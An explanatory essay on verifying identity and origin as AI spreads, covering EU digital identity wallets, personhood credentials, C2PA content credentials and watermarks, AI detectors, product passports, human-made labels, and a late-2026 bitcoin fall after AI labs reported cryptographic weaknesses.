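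Other counts are slightly better. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three of the 27 countries had delivered wallets. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker of 37 European jurisdictions, also listed three wallets in production on 26 October. The counts probably differ because they define a wallet differently. The tracker lists Denmark's app as "live / pending" because it can confirm age and identity but lacks the full set of functions.

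Certification is another obstacle. In early 2026, no country had deployed or certified a wallet, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Biometric Update, *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, 2026). In April, ENISA was still consulting on a draft certification scheme (Interoperable Europe). By May, three countries had applied for official approval, and Estonia's state IT agency, RIA, expected them to launch certified wallets by the end of the year (*Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*). Despite its reputation for digital government, Estonia opened its own tender only that month and expected to need about a year to sign a contract.

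Germany plans to launch its digital wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners, starting with the identity card, followed by the driving licence (Reuters' *Wildberger* (2026)). In September, Leisegang's *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“* (2026) reported that the digital ministry still had security problems to solve and that the government might postpone the launch if risks remained. The January date still stood on 23 November, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026). The magazine expects that banks could use the wallet to identify customers.

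Even where a wallet exists, most firms don't yet have to accept it. RIA gives the end of 2026 as the date for public services and the end of 2027 for some private ones, which may include banks and telephone companies. People can choose whether to use a wallet, so businesses will need other checks for years.

Mayo (2026) argues in *29. EUDIW hoists a red flag* that the EU Digital Identity Wallet verifies credentials without establishing who is presenting them. This is partly right, because a user who gives a friend their phone and its unlocking code also lets the friend use their identity. But a stranger with only a cloned voice has neither the phone nor the code, so the wallet would still block much of the impersonation that AI has made easy.

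### Proving only that someone is a person

Product reviewers can stay anonymous as long as one person can't pose as a thousand. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a credential that would make this possible. (Steven Adler worked at OpenAI and is not the legal scholar who wrote about art.) The proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or defeat strong cryptography.

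An issuer gives each person at most one credential, perhaps after a meeting or a check of existing government records. The user's device then computes a separate pseudonym for each website, in a way that nobody can reverse:

pseudonym = function of (user's secret, website's name)

A person always has the same pseudonym on a given site, so a site that bans a spammer can keep the spammer out. Pseudonyms on different sites look unrelated, so even if the sites and the issuer pool their records, they can't tell from the pseudonyms which accounts belong to the same person. The credential only limits how many accounts each person can open, and doesn't show that the holder is honest or that a human is typing.

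World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest attempt to build something like this. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's irises and turns them into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a World ID on their phone, and in many countries some cryptocurrency as well. By late 2025 World had verified about 17 million people, less than 2% of its goal of a billion.

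Regulators in many countries have objected to World's scans. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it gave people too little information and had scanned minors. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered a halt that May, finding the collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people for scans because payment can undermine free consent. In May 2025, a Kenyan court ordered World to delete Kenyans' biometric data.

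The hardest dispute is about deletion. In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority ordered World to provide a proper way for people to erase their data. But a system that admits each person only once has to keep a record of whom it has admitted, because anyone who can erase their iris code can enrol again. World splits each code into encrypted pieces held by different organisations, which it says makes the data anonymous and puts it outside the right to deletion. Splitting the data makes theft harder, but if the system can still recognise an iris it has already scanned, it is fair to doubt that the data is anonymous.

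### Exclusion, tracking and rented credentials

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. If banks and employers come to expect a digital ID wallet, these people will find it harder to open an account or get a job, and so will people who have papers but no suitable phone. World has an advantage here because its iris scan requires no papers, though somebody still has to bring an Orb, its scanning device, within reach. Any firm that relies on digital credentials should keep a slower route open for everyone else, such as an in-person appointment. That route will be expensive, and criminals will try to use it too.

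Digital rights groups warn that the EU wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Good cryptography removes only part of this risk. More websites may ask for a name once asking is effortless, and selective disclosure doesn't help a user who has to disclose everything to use the site. The EU system will at least require firms to register before requesting data from a wallet, which gives regulators a list of firms to watch.

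People can also sell or rent genuine credentials. In 2023, news reports described a black market in which buyers in China paid about $30 for World IDs that people in poorer countries had registered. For a site that relies on these credentials, the cost of faking a customer becomes the price of buying or renting one. If a spammer earns $5 from an account before the site bans it, paying $30 for a credential loses money on one site. But sites can't link a credential's pseudonyms, which protects honest users from tracking, so a spammer could use the same credential to open accounts on ten sites and earn $50.

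Periodically rechecking the holder's face or iris would make personhood credentials harder to rent, but also somewhat less convenient and private. The credentials offer no protection for large sums, since $30 is trivial to someone hoping to steal $25 million.

Relying on a few issuers creates a different danger. A government that is the only issuer can shut a critic out of much of the internet by revoking one credential, and criminals who steal a single signing key could invent millions of people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues therefore favour having several issuers. This loosens the limit on accounts, because a person who enrols with five issuers can open five accounts on a site that accepts them all. Most sites could tolerate that, since their current problem is people who open thousands.

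## Choosing a system for proving origin

A newspaper or shop that knows who it is dealing with still has to decide whether to believe them. A photographer with a verified name can sign a picture of a staged scene, and a factory can sign a label that names the wrong country. Both signatures will be valid. A signed record shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

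Physical goods have a second gap. The record for a handbag may be accurate, but only a tag connects it to the bag itself. If someone puts a genuine tag on a fake bag, the bag will pass every digital check.

None of the seven main systems closes both gaps, though a guarantor at least pays when a statement proves false.

| System | What it can show | Who has to take part | Main cost | How it usually fails |
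|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed capture and content credentials | Which device or program produced a file, and how it changed | Makers of cameras and software, publishers, platforms | Compatible equipment and new publishing software | Platforms strip the data, or somebody staged the scene |
| Watermarks on AI output | That a participating firm's AI made or edited a file | AI firms | Little per file | Forgers use other tools |
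| AI detectors | How likely it is that AI made something | Only the person checking | Little per file | False accusations |
| Public ledgers | That nobody has changed or removed an entry | Every firm that handles the item | Running a shared system | The first entry is false |
| Digital product passports | What a firm declared about a product | Every firm selling that kind of product | Collecting data and tagging products | The tag is on the wrong item |
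| Human-made labels | That somebody promised a person did the work | Makers and a certifier | Certification | The maker lies |
| Guarantors | That somebody has promised to pay for errors | One solvent firm | A fee or a higher price | The firm can't or won't pay |

### Content credentials from camera to viewer

*Content credentials* are signed data that travel with an image, video or other file and describe how somebody made and edited it. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, AI firms and news organisations. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. C2PA (2025) describes a process that goes roughly like this:

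1. The camera computes a short code from the picture's data. Any change to the file would produce a different code. The camera puts the code in a record, states there that it created the picture, and signs the record with a secret key.
2. A certificate from an authority on C2PA's list vouches for the key. An outside service can add a time stamp, which shows that the signed file existed by a certain moment.
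3. A picture editor crops the photograph. The editing program writes a new signed record, which describes the crop and names the original as its source.
4. The newspaper publishes the picture, ideally with a signature of its own.
5. The reader's software recomputes the code, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signatures and certificates.

The newspaper needs its own signature because the main one now verifies only the camera or program, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, an account of an industry meeting in April 2026. A separate list of verified news publishers helps readers confirm that a newspaper's signature is authentic. Neither signature shows that the caption is accurate, and C2PA says that credentials don't judge whether the recorded history is "true".

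The chain often breaks between the fourth and fifth steps. When a social network shrinks the picture, the file changes and the code no longer matches. Many networks also discard the record. C2PA addresses this by storing a copy of the record online and hiding a watermark in the picture that leads back to it. Software can also search for the record by what the picture looks like, but that finds near matches, so a person should check the result.

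Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that only two arrangements justify high confidence: a signed record made in a highly secure environment, and such a record with a linked watermark added. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, says an ordinary offline camera falls short unless its hardware has a protected area for the signing key.

Apple has gone further by putting the key in the image sensor. It introduced its own system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September (Apple, 2026). Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains how it works. When the owner turns on a special mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter them. If the owner later wants proof, Apple's servers check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture with minimal processing, and sign the result. Anyone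 can then compare the photograph in circulation with what the sensor recorded.

All these pictures carry the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer. Gregory, who works for the human rights group WITNESS and whom Apple briefed before the launch, thinks this is the most reliable approach to capture so far. But a camera pointed at a fake picture on a screen still records real light. Apple runs an AI check for suspicious sensor data, but its technical paper doesn't specify whether that check looks for photographs of screens. At launch, people in China couldn't use the feature at all, and people in the EU couldn't take signed pictures.

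Sony's cameras address the screen problem by recording depth, which can sometimes show that the subject was three-dimensional. Individual photographers have been able to buy Sony's service since 2 December 2026. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* gives the price as $24.99 a year for the signing licence, plus $7.99 a month for 30 shareable reports. The total is about $121 a year before tax, a small expense for a professional but not for someone who sells a few pictures a year.

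### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Nikon added image signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the fault, later got his camera to sign an AI-made picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon suspended the service and withdrew every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Honest photographers were affected too, because Nikon told them their pictures' credentials no longer counted as proof. Stout reports that the service still hadn't returned by December 2026.

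The pug image still passed after Nikon withdrew the certificates because the available checking tools didn't check by default whether a certificate was still valid. When Horshack turned on that check, his fakes failed. C2PA recommends storing evidence with each file that the certificate was valid when the camera signed it, but that wouldn't have helped here, since the certificates were valid until Nikon withdrew them. Anyone relying on a credential should therefore use a tool that checks whether its certificate has been withdrawn.

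A forger needs only one weak device among all those that checking tools accept. Still, one faulty camera model doesn't discredit signed capture, and Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. C2PA has since become stricter. Kaptur reports that until recently a firm could join the interim list of accepted signers by doing little more than emailing a certificate. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026, and new products have to pass its conformance programme to join the official one. Files signed under the old rules are still valid under them, so a buyer should also ask which list the signer was on.

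### Do platforms keep and show the data?

The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with credentials to eight large social platforms. All eight stripped the credentials, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. A platform that strips credentials from an AI video probably strips them from a genuine news photograph too.

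A larger test gave somewhat better results. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter took more than 200 images and videos made with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

| Platform | AI posts it labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
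| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit. But the reporter used well-known tools and didn't try to hide anything, so the platforms would presumably do worse against a forger. On Instagram, at least, a missing label is almost no evidence that a post is genuine.

Some of the failures happen because firms write and read different data. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* notes that Instagram seems to read an older kind of photo metadata and ignore content credentials, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Meta's AI writes only the older kind, so its pictures carry nothing that LinkedIn reads. This looks fairly easy to fix, which supports IPTC managing director Brendan Quinn's view that platforms mainly lack the will.

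Signing a picture is becoming much easier in 2026, but getting the proof to viewers is still hard. Besides Apple and Sony devices, Google's Pixel phones and several Leica cameras can sign pictures, and in May Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a system for two of its models. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but haven't released anything that uses it. The Canadian broadcaster CBC and European partners have demonstrated a complete chain for video, from camera to viewer. Kaptur reports that most newsrooms can't do this yet because older software drops the credentials.

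Credentials are therefore most useful to someone who gets the file directly from the photographer or views it on the publisher's own site. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) sensibly argues for introducing them first in elections, courts and newsrooms, because they can raise confidence in signed material but provide no information about unsigned material.

Kaptur describes a Norwegian-led study of about 2,000 news consumers in three countries, in which credentials raised trust in both the picture and its source. The outlets that people trusted least gained the most. That helps an honest local paper, but a propaganda site with a certified camera might gain as well, since the credential doesn't cover the caption.

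### Watermarks and AI detectors

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market. Systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* describes that grace period as the only extension the July amendment gave to the Act's transparency rules, though the amendment postponed other parts of the Act for longer. The European Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

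The last deadline passed only days ago, so nobody knows yet how many firms comply. Even if most do, a scammer can use a tool from a firm that ignores the law, so an unmarked picture may still be fake. A mark doesn't prove that a picture is deceptive either. Apple plans to add Google's SynthID watermark to most edited images, and some of those will be real photographs with a tidied background.

A watermark of this kind is a hidden pattern in the picture or sound that should survive cropping and compression. Google lets people check for SynthID by asking its chatbot, Gemini. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) tried this with a doctored photograph from the official White House account and got conflicting answers. A chatbot may be the wrong tool for this check because it can give a confident reply that doesn't match the watermark software's result.

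Microsoft also warns of attacks that make real pictures look AI-made, or the reverse. If copies of a genuine photograph carried an AI mark, a politician caught in it could exploit the liar's dividend by citing the mark as evidence that the photograph was fake.

AI detectors work without anyone's cooperation because they analyze the file itself. Many people ask a chatbot instead, which is a bad idea. In NewsGuard's tests, only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 10% of Gemini's and 13% of Grok's stated that the chatbot couldn't reliably detect AI content.

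Purpose-built detectors are better, and the best text detectors are more accurate than their reputation suggests. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several and found that the best one wrongly flagged almost no human passages of reasonable length. But when few submissions are AI-written, even a small error rate can mean that many of the flagged ones are human. Suppose 20 of 1,000 novels sent to a publisher are AI-written, and a detector catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. That is about 10 human novels, so more than a third of the flagged novels were written by people. Such a result is a reasonable basis for questioning an author, but not for cancelling a contract.

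### Connecting a record to an object

A photograph can carry its own record because both are data, but a handbag needs a tag, and tags vary widely in quality. If a brand prints a code on each bag, counterfeiters can copy one code onto a thousand fakes. The brand may notice that the same code was scanned in Lima and Seoul within an hour, but that doesn't show which bag is real.

A chip with its own secret key is much harder to copy, for the same reason that a phone makes a good login device. The key shows that the chip is genuine, but the chip could still have been moved from another bag. A chip that breaks when removed gives the buyer some assurance that this hasn't happened.

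Luxury brands and diamond companies have put such records on *public ledgers*, shared databases in which each new entry depends on the earlier ones, so nobody can change past entries unnoticed. This is useful if the people keeping the record don't trust one another. If buyers already trust the brand, an ordinary database run by the brand works nearly as well. Neither system corrects a false first entry, and the ledger preserves it.

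The EU's *digital product passports* make the seller responsible for the first entry. Firms have to give each product an identifier and register it, with some data about the product, in a central registry that is now live. The European Commission's *Digital Product Passport Registry now live* says firms can request a secure electronic proof of registration. That proof shows that a firm filed a declaration, not that an inspector looked at the goods.

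Certain large batteries will be the first products to need passports, from 18 February 2027, according to the European Circular Economy Stakeholder Platform's *New Digital Product Passport Registry goes live*. The Commission expects to adopt the rules for textiles, aluminium and tyres in the second half of 2027 and for furniture in 2028 (Renoon's *Digital Product Passport latest updates*). Clothing firms are expected to get about 18 months to comply, according to Mondaq's *Digital Product Passports*, so most clothes probably won't need a passport until 2029. The textile rules may not cover leather handbags.

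These passports are mainly meant to inform people about materials, repair and recycling. They will help against counterfeits mostly by giving customs officers and shops an identifier to look up.

### Who pays, and who gets shut out

A system for proving origin does little for the first people who join. Suppose 5% of pictures are fake, no fake carries a valid credential, and a photographer starts signing pictures. In principle, this removes all doubt about the photographer's pictures. But if one site in three preserves the credential and one viewer in ten opens it, the photographer gets a thirtieth of the benefit and still has to do all the work of signing.

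Later on, the people who haven't joined face the same suspicion as owners of untested paintings.

| Genuine pictures with credentials | Fakes among pictures without them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

At 1% adoption, nobody has reason to suspect an unsigned picture. Once adoption reaches 95%, an unsigned picture is as likely to be fake as genuine, even though the number of fakes hasn't grown. A bystander whose old phone can't sign pictures then has trouble getting anyone to believe a real photograph. The World Privacy Forum likewise says that missing C2PA data can count against a file.

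Shared systems often fail before they are widely adopted. IBM and the shipping company Maersk built TradeLens, a ledger for shipping data, and shut it down in early 2023 because too little of the industry had joined. Rival shipping lines had good reason to hesitate before paying to join a platform that a competitor had helped build. Camera signing has a similar problem, since photographers and newsrooms pay for it, but the online platforms that decide whether viewers see the signature gain little from showing it.

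A legal duty solves the early-adopter problem by making everybody join at once. But the cost of joining is partly fixed, which hurts small firms. If setting up product passports costs €5,000, a brand that sells 100,000 bags pays 5 cents a bag, and a workshop that sells 50 pays €100. The workshop can't opt out, because selling a product without a required passport may be illegal in the EU.

I think any compulsory scheme should include a free basic tool and an accepted alternative for people who can't use it. Otherwise buyers will take a missing credential as a sign of fraud, when often it just means the seller is small. The Norwegian study suggests voluntary credentials could even favour small publishers, who have the most trust to gain, but only if the credentials reach their readers.

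### Should proof of human work be public infrastructure?

Proving that work is human raises the same questions about who pays and who controls the checks. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) argues that this proof is too important to leave to luxury labels. Since buyers often can't recognise human work, workers can earn a premium for it only if somebody verifies it. Whoever runs the verification then controls who gets the premium. If a platform runs it, workers who leave may lose the record they have built up, much as freelancers lose their reviews.

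They therefore want workers to be able to take proof of their work from one platform to another. The proof would record what each person did, such as writing a report, reviewing it or accepting legal responsibility for it. It wouldn't involve constant monitoring, and outsiders would audit any system that scored people's work for authenticity. McGurk and Khachaturov call this labour infrastructure. They don't say that a government has to run it, but their argument easily supports public involvement, because a public body has less reason than a platform to lock workers in and could offer certification to people who can't afford private certification.

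The most basic objection is that there may not be much of a premium to protect. McGurk and Khachaturov rely on labelling experiments such as Imas and Mandel's, but they accept that nobody has shown a durable price premium in a real market saturated with AI. Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI images, shows that some people want a separate market, but not that they pay more there. Historically, factories generally drove down the earnings of hand workers instead of making their work a luxury.

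A further problem is that most work will probably involve some AI, which is why McGurk and Khachaturov want to record each person's role. But they also report Imas and Mandel's finding that even a little AI involvement sharply lowers what people will pay for art. If buyers treat "human-made" as all or nothing, an artist who discloses that AI helped with the background could lose most of the premium for human-made work, while one who says nothing could keep it.

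One proposal for limiting surveillance is to collect only the minimum record that a particular claim needs. I doubt such a minimum exists for authorship. A signed statement that "I wrote this" respects the writer's privacy but proves very little. Recording every keystroke would seriously intrude on that privacy and still wouldn't show whether the writer was copying someone else's words.

The proposal is much stronger for work where the buyer is paying for someone to take responsibility. A patient can look up whether a doctor has a licence, and the doctor remains liable for a bad diagnosis whether or not AI helped. The record doesn't have to show how much of the thinking was human. Extending such registers to more occupations, and letting workers carry their records between employers, seems like a sensible use of public money. Paying a public office to certify that novels were written by humans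 doesn't seem sensible, at least until the office has some way to check.

### A news photograph, a handbag and a hand-written novel

**The news photograph.** An agency offers a newspaper a picture that supposedly shows Tuesday's flood in a particular town. The picture editor should ask for the original signed file and check it with a tool that looks for withdrawn certificates. A valid signature shows what kind of camera took the picture and roughly when, which exposes both AI images and photographs of earlier floods passed off as new. Depth data, if the camera records any, helps rule out a photograph of a screen.

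None of this proves which town the picture shows. The editor can check that by phoning the photographer and comparing the picture with a street map or with other people's pictures of the same flood. If a bystander sends an unsigned picture, the editor has only those checks to rely on, but they are often enough. The newspaper should then sign what it publishes. A reader who sees the picture on social media should look for it on the newspaper's own site.

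Someone wants to buy a used handbag online for $2,000. A fake would be worth $100, so buying one by mistake would cost the buyer $1,900. If 5% of such bags are fake, the expected loss is $95. A chip and a matching entry in the brand's records would reduce the risk, but the buyer would still have to trust that nobody had moved the chip from a real bag to a fake.

A guarantor that inspects the bag and promises a full refund is the better choice, provided it is solvent and the buyer could sue it. The fee also helps the buyer estimate how often the guarantor is wrong. If the firm charges $40 and has to cover each $1,900 loss, it can stay in business only if fewer than about 2% of the bags it passes are fake. Guarantors do make mistakes. In 2025 an American judge found the resale site StockX liable for selling 37 pairs of fake Nike shoes, although it had promised customers authentic ones. Before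 paying, the buyer should read the refund terms, including how long the guarantee lasts and who decides whether a bag is fake.

The best way to prove the origin of a hand-written novel depends on whether the buyer wants the manuscript or the text. A collector who wants pages in a famous author's handwriting should have an expert examine the paper, the ink and the ownership record. A publisher that wants a novel written without AI help has a harder problem, because anybody can copy out AI text with a pen.

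The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. It relies mainly on the author's declaration and allows minor uses of AI such as checking spelling. The mark is inexpensive and makes a lie more embarrassing, but a publisher with real money at stake needs stronger evidence. An editor who discusses several drafts with the author in person will learn a good deal about who made the choices in the book. An AI detector can show which manuscripts need a longer conversation.

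The contract should then make the author guarantee the book's origin. Returning the advance wouldn't be enough to deter a cheat, so if the guarantee proves false, the author should also owe the publisher's costs of printing and withdrawing the book. New authors may not be able to pay those costs, so for a first novel the publisher mostly relies on the editor's judgement and the author's wish to publish a second.

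## Judging digital scarcity when cryptography weakens

Signed photographs, login keys, digital identity wallets and electronic bills of lading all depend on nobody being able to produce another person's digital signature without that person's secret key. In December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, and bitcoin lost more than a quarter of its price in four days. Bitcoin is a good case for studying how such a weakness affects a price, because only a signature shows who may spend a coin on its ledger.

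### Keys, signatures and hashes

Digital signature software first picks a very large random number, the *secret key*, and uses it to compute a *public key*, which anyone may see. To sign a message, the software combines the message with the secret key. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature in a fraction of a second.

Bitcoin and many other systems use *elliptic curves* for this. A rule lets the software "add" two points on a curve to get a third. Everybody begins from the same published point, and the public key is that point added to itself as many times as the secret key says:

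public key = secret key × starting point

The software computes the public key by repeated doubling, from 1 copy to 2 to 4 and so on, so even a 77-digit secret key needs only a few hundred steps. For keys of the usual size, the best published method for recovering the secret key from the public key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years.

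A signature therefore takes an enormous amount of computation to forge and almost none to verify. But nobody has proved that the backward calculation has to be hard. A single mathematical discovery could make every signature of the same type easier to forge.

Cryptographers call a method "broken" once somebody finds an attack that is clearly faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count, although a machine that could do 2⁸⁰ steps in two weeks would need 40,000 years to finish it. An investor therefore can't learn much from the word "broken" alone.

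A weakness in elliptic curves need not affect *RSA* or *hashes*. RSA, an older method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A hash, like the short code that a signing camera computes from a picture, involves no secret key. For a good hash, nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same code.

### Bitcoin's two kinds of scarcity

Bitcoin's rules cap the supply at 21 million coins, of which about 20 million exist. New coins go to *miners*, who compete to add blocks of transactions to the ledger. Thousands of users run software that checks every block and rejects any that pays a miner too much. In August 2010 a bug let somebody create 184 billion bitcoins. Within hours, users had switched to corrected software and abandoned the blocks that contained the extra coins.

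Ownership, by contrast, depends on signatures. The ledger assigns each coin to a key, and whoever can sign with that key can spend the coin. A thief who worked out the secret key could produce a valid signature, and every user's software would accept the transfer. The theft would create no new coins. Similarly, if someone forged the ownership papers for gold in a vault, an assay could still confirm that the bars were gold, but not who owned them.

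The cap could therefore hold while the price collapsed, since few people will pay much for something a stranger can take. Breaking the cryptography could also put more coins on the market without creating any. Several million bitcoins probably belong to people who have lost their keys, though nobody can tell whether unmoved coins are lost or simply being held. If 3 million of the 20 million coins are lost and thieves recovered them all, the number available to sell would rise from 17 million to 20 million, or by about 18%.

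Some coins are more exposed than others. VPNLab's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on fears that AI will break its cryptography* (2026) explains that many addresses reveal only a hash of the public key until the owner first spends from them. Without the public key, a thief can't start working backward to the private key. Some addresses, both old and recent, reveal the public key from the start. Sending a payment also briefly exposes a hidden key, so a very fast attack could succeed then. Mining and the links between blocks also use a hash, which none of the recent warnings mention.

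### What became public, and when

By the end of November, people on social media were claiming that an AI had broken RSA-2048, a version of RSA used across the web. Citing the Financial Times, Tangermann (2026) says in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* that the claims seem overblown for now.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on *post-quantum cryptography*, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. The attack would itself need a quantum computer. WIRED wrote the same day, in a post carried by Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), that the research didn't appear to affect today's encryption, "despite doomsday rumors". That was right about the paper, but anyone who concluded that today's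 encryption was safe had reason to reconsider two days later.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, issued a notice about "recent discoveries" by AI companies. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice as saying that these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, a joint statement from the NSA, a White House office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The two texts are compatible, because the notice was for people who run classified systems, whose secrets may have to last for decades, but traders could easily have read them as contradictory.

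Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper. The centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

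Without details, outsiders relied on hints. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected these on 4 December. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense.

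Bitcoin uses a different 256-bit curve from P-256. A flaw peculiar to P-256 wouldn't affect it, but a faster attack on all 256-bit curves would. Bitcoin doesn't use RSA, so even if the rumour about RSA-2048 was false, that gave bitcoin owners little reassurance.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had separately found cryptographic weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a program's code won't remove them. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the dates of discovery, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

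### How prices moved

Bitcoin ended Tuesday 1 December near $59,600, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). VPNLab reports that it was still near $59,500 on Thursday morning, after the NSA's notice. It then fell by as much as 14% that day, to $50,926, its lowest since August 2024. Hou (2026) reports in Yicai's *安全忧虑冲击下比特币暴跌*, a Chinese market report, that it had recovered to $52,948 by the end of New York trading.

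Bitcoin was at $49,581 by early Friday evening in London, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026). The steepest fall came that night. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Falls Below $42,000* (2026) relays CoinDesk's report of a drop from about $47,500 to under $42,000 in roughly half an hour. By Saturday evening the price was $43,230, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026).

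Other assets moved the opposite way on Thursday. Gold rose more than 2%, to above $3,750 an ounce, Hou reports. Shares in the security firms Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 13%, 14% and 14%. The security firms' gains make sense even if nobody carries out an attack, because their customers may now pay for upgrades sooner. Gold's rise is weaker evidence because the price was still about a quarter below $5,000, a level it had topped in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Misses the Macro Trade as Retail Dives Into Gold, Stocks* (2026).

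The best evidence that worries about cryptography caused Thursday's fall comes from smaller cryptocurrencies. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026), a Reuters report, says that three tokens traders saw as safer from quantum computers rose over 24 hours: NEAR by nearly 10%, Zcash by around 30% and Quantus by nearly 40%. A general flight from cryptocurrency would not have favoured them. These are small markets, though, and Zcash's protected products were still in development.

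Bitcoin reached a record $126,080 on 6 October 2025, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bitcoin Plunges Below $42,000*. By 1 December 2026 it had fallen 53%. Four-fifths of its dollar loss between the record and Saturday evening came before the NSA published anything.

Bitcoin's price fell 23% in November alone. *Anthropic and Bitcoin Are Both Falling* (Daodu, 2026) describes investors withdrawing $4.4 billion from American bitcoin funds in a month while shares also fell. *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) quotes a data firm that also blames October's $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance, uncertainty about US regulation and the prospect of higher interest rates.

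**Forced selling.** A trader with $10,000 can borrow enough to hold $100,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls 10%, the $10,000 is gone, and the exchange automatically sells the bitcoin. That pushes the price down further and wipes out the next trader. According to Faisal, exchanges closed $3.9 billion of positions this way during bitcoin's fall below $42,000, including over $2 billion in one hour.

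CoinDesk counted about $8.3 billion of net selling in futures, which are contracts on the price, from Thursday morning to the Friday night crash. Net selling in spot trading, where people exchange actual coins, was $349 million. This suggests that borrowed money drove much of the fall, though some of the futures sales were presumably bets against bitcoin. Owners of actual coins also sold, and VPNLab cites an estimate by the analytics firm Glassnode that they took $4 billion of losses on Thursday.

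### Was the fall an informed signal of AI progress?

The people who knew about the findings in advance included researchers at two AI companies, government officials and at least some Cloudflare staff. If they had sold heavily before 2 December, bitcoin's price should have weakened, but it rose from about $58,100 on 21 November to $59,600 on 1 December. Someone investing a modest sum could still have traded on the secret without moving the price.

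A leak doesn't explain November's larger fall any better. Nvidia fell 14% after a report that regulators were reviewing its accounts, and Anthropic's newly listed shares fell 8.5% in a day. Exchanges closed $2.4 billion of leveraged cryptocurrency positions in one day that month. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) gives a similar figure, $2.2 billion, for the 24 hours up to Thursday's low. So forced selling on this scale didn't require news about cryptography.

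None of the press accounts cited here presents evidence of insider trading. That proves little, because the reporters were explaining a crash and didn't examine who sold before the notice. Stronger evidence would be a large bet against bitcoin, placed just before 2 December by somebody with access to the findings. Outsiders will find this harder to investigate because the labs withheld the dates of the discovery.

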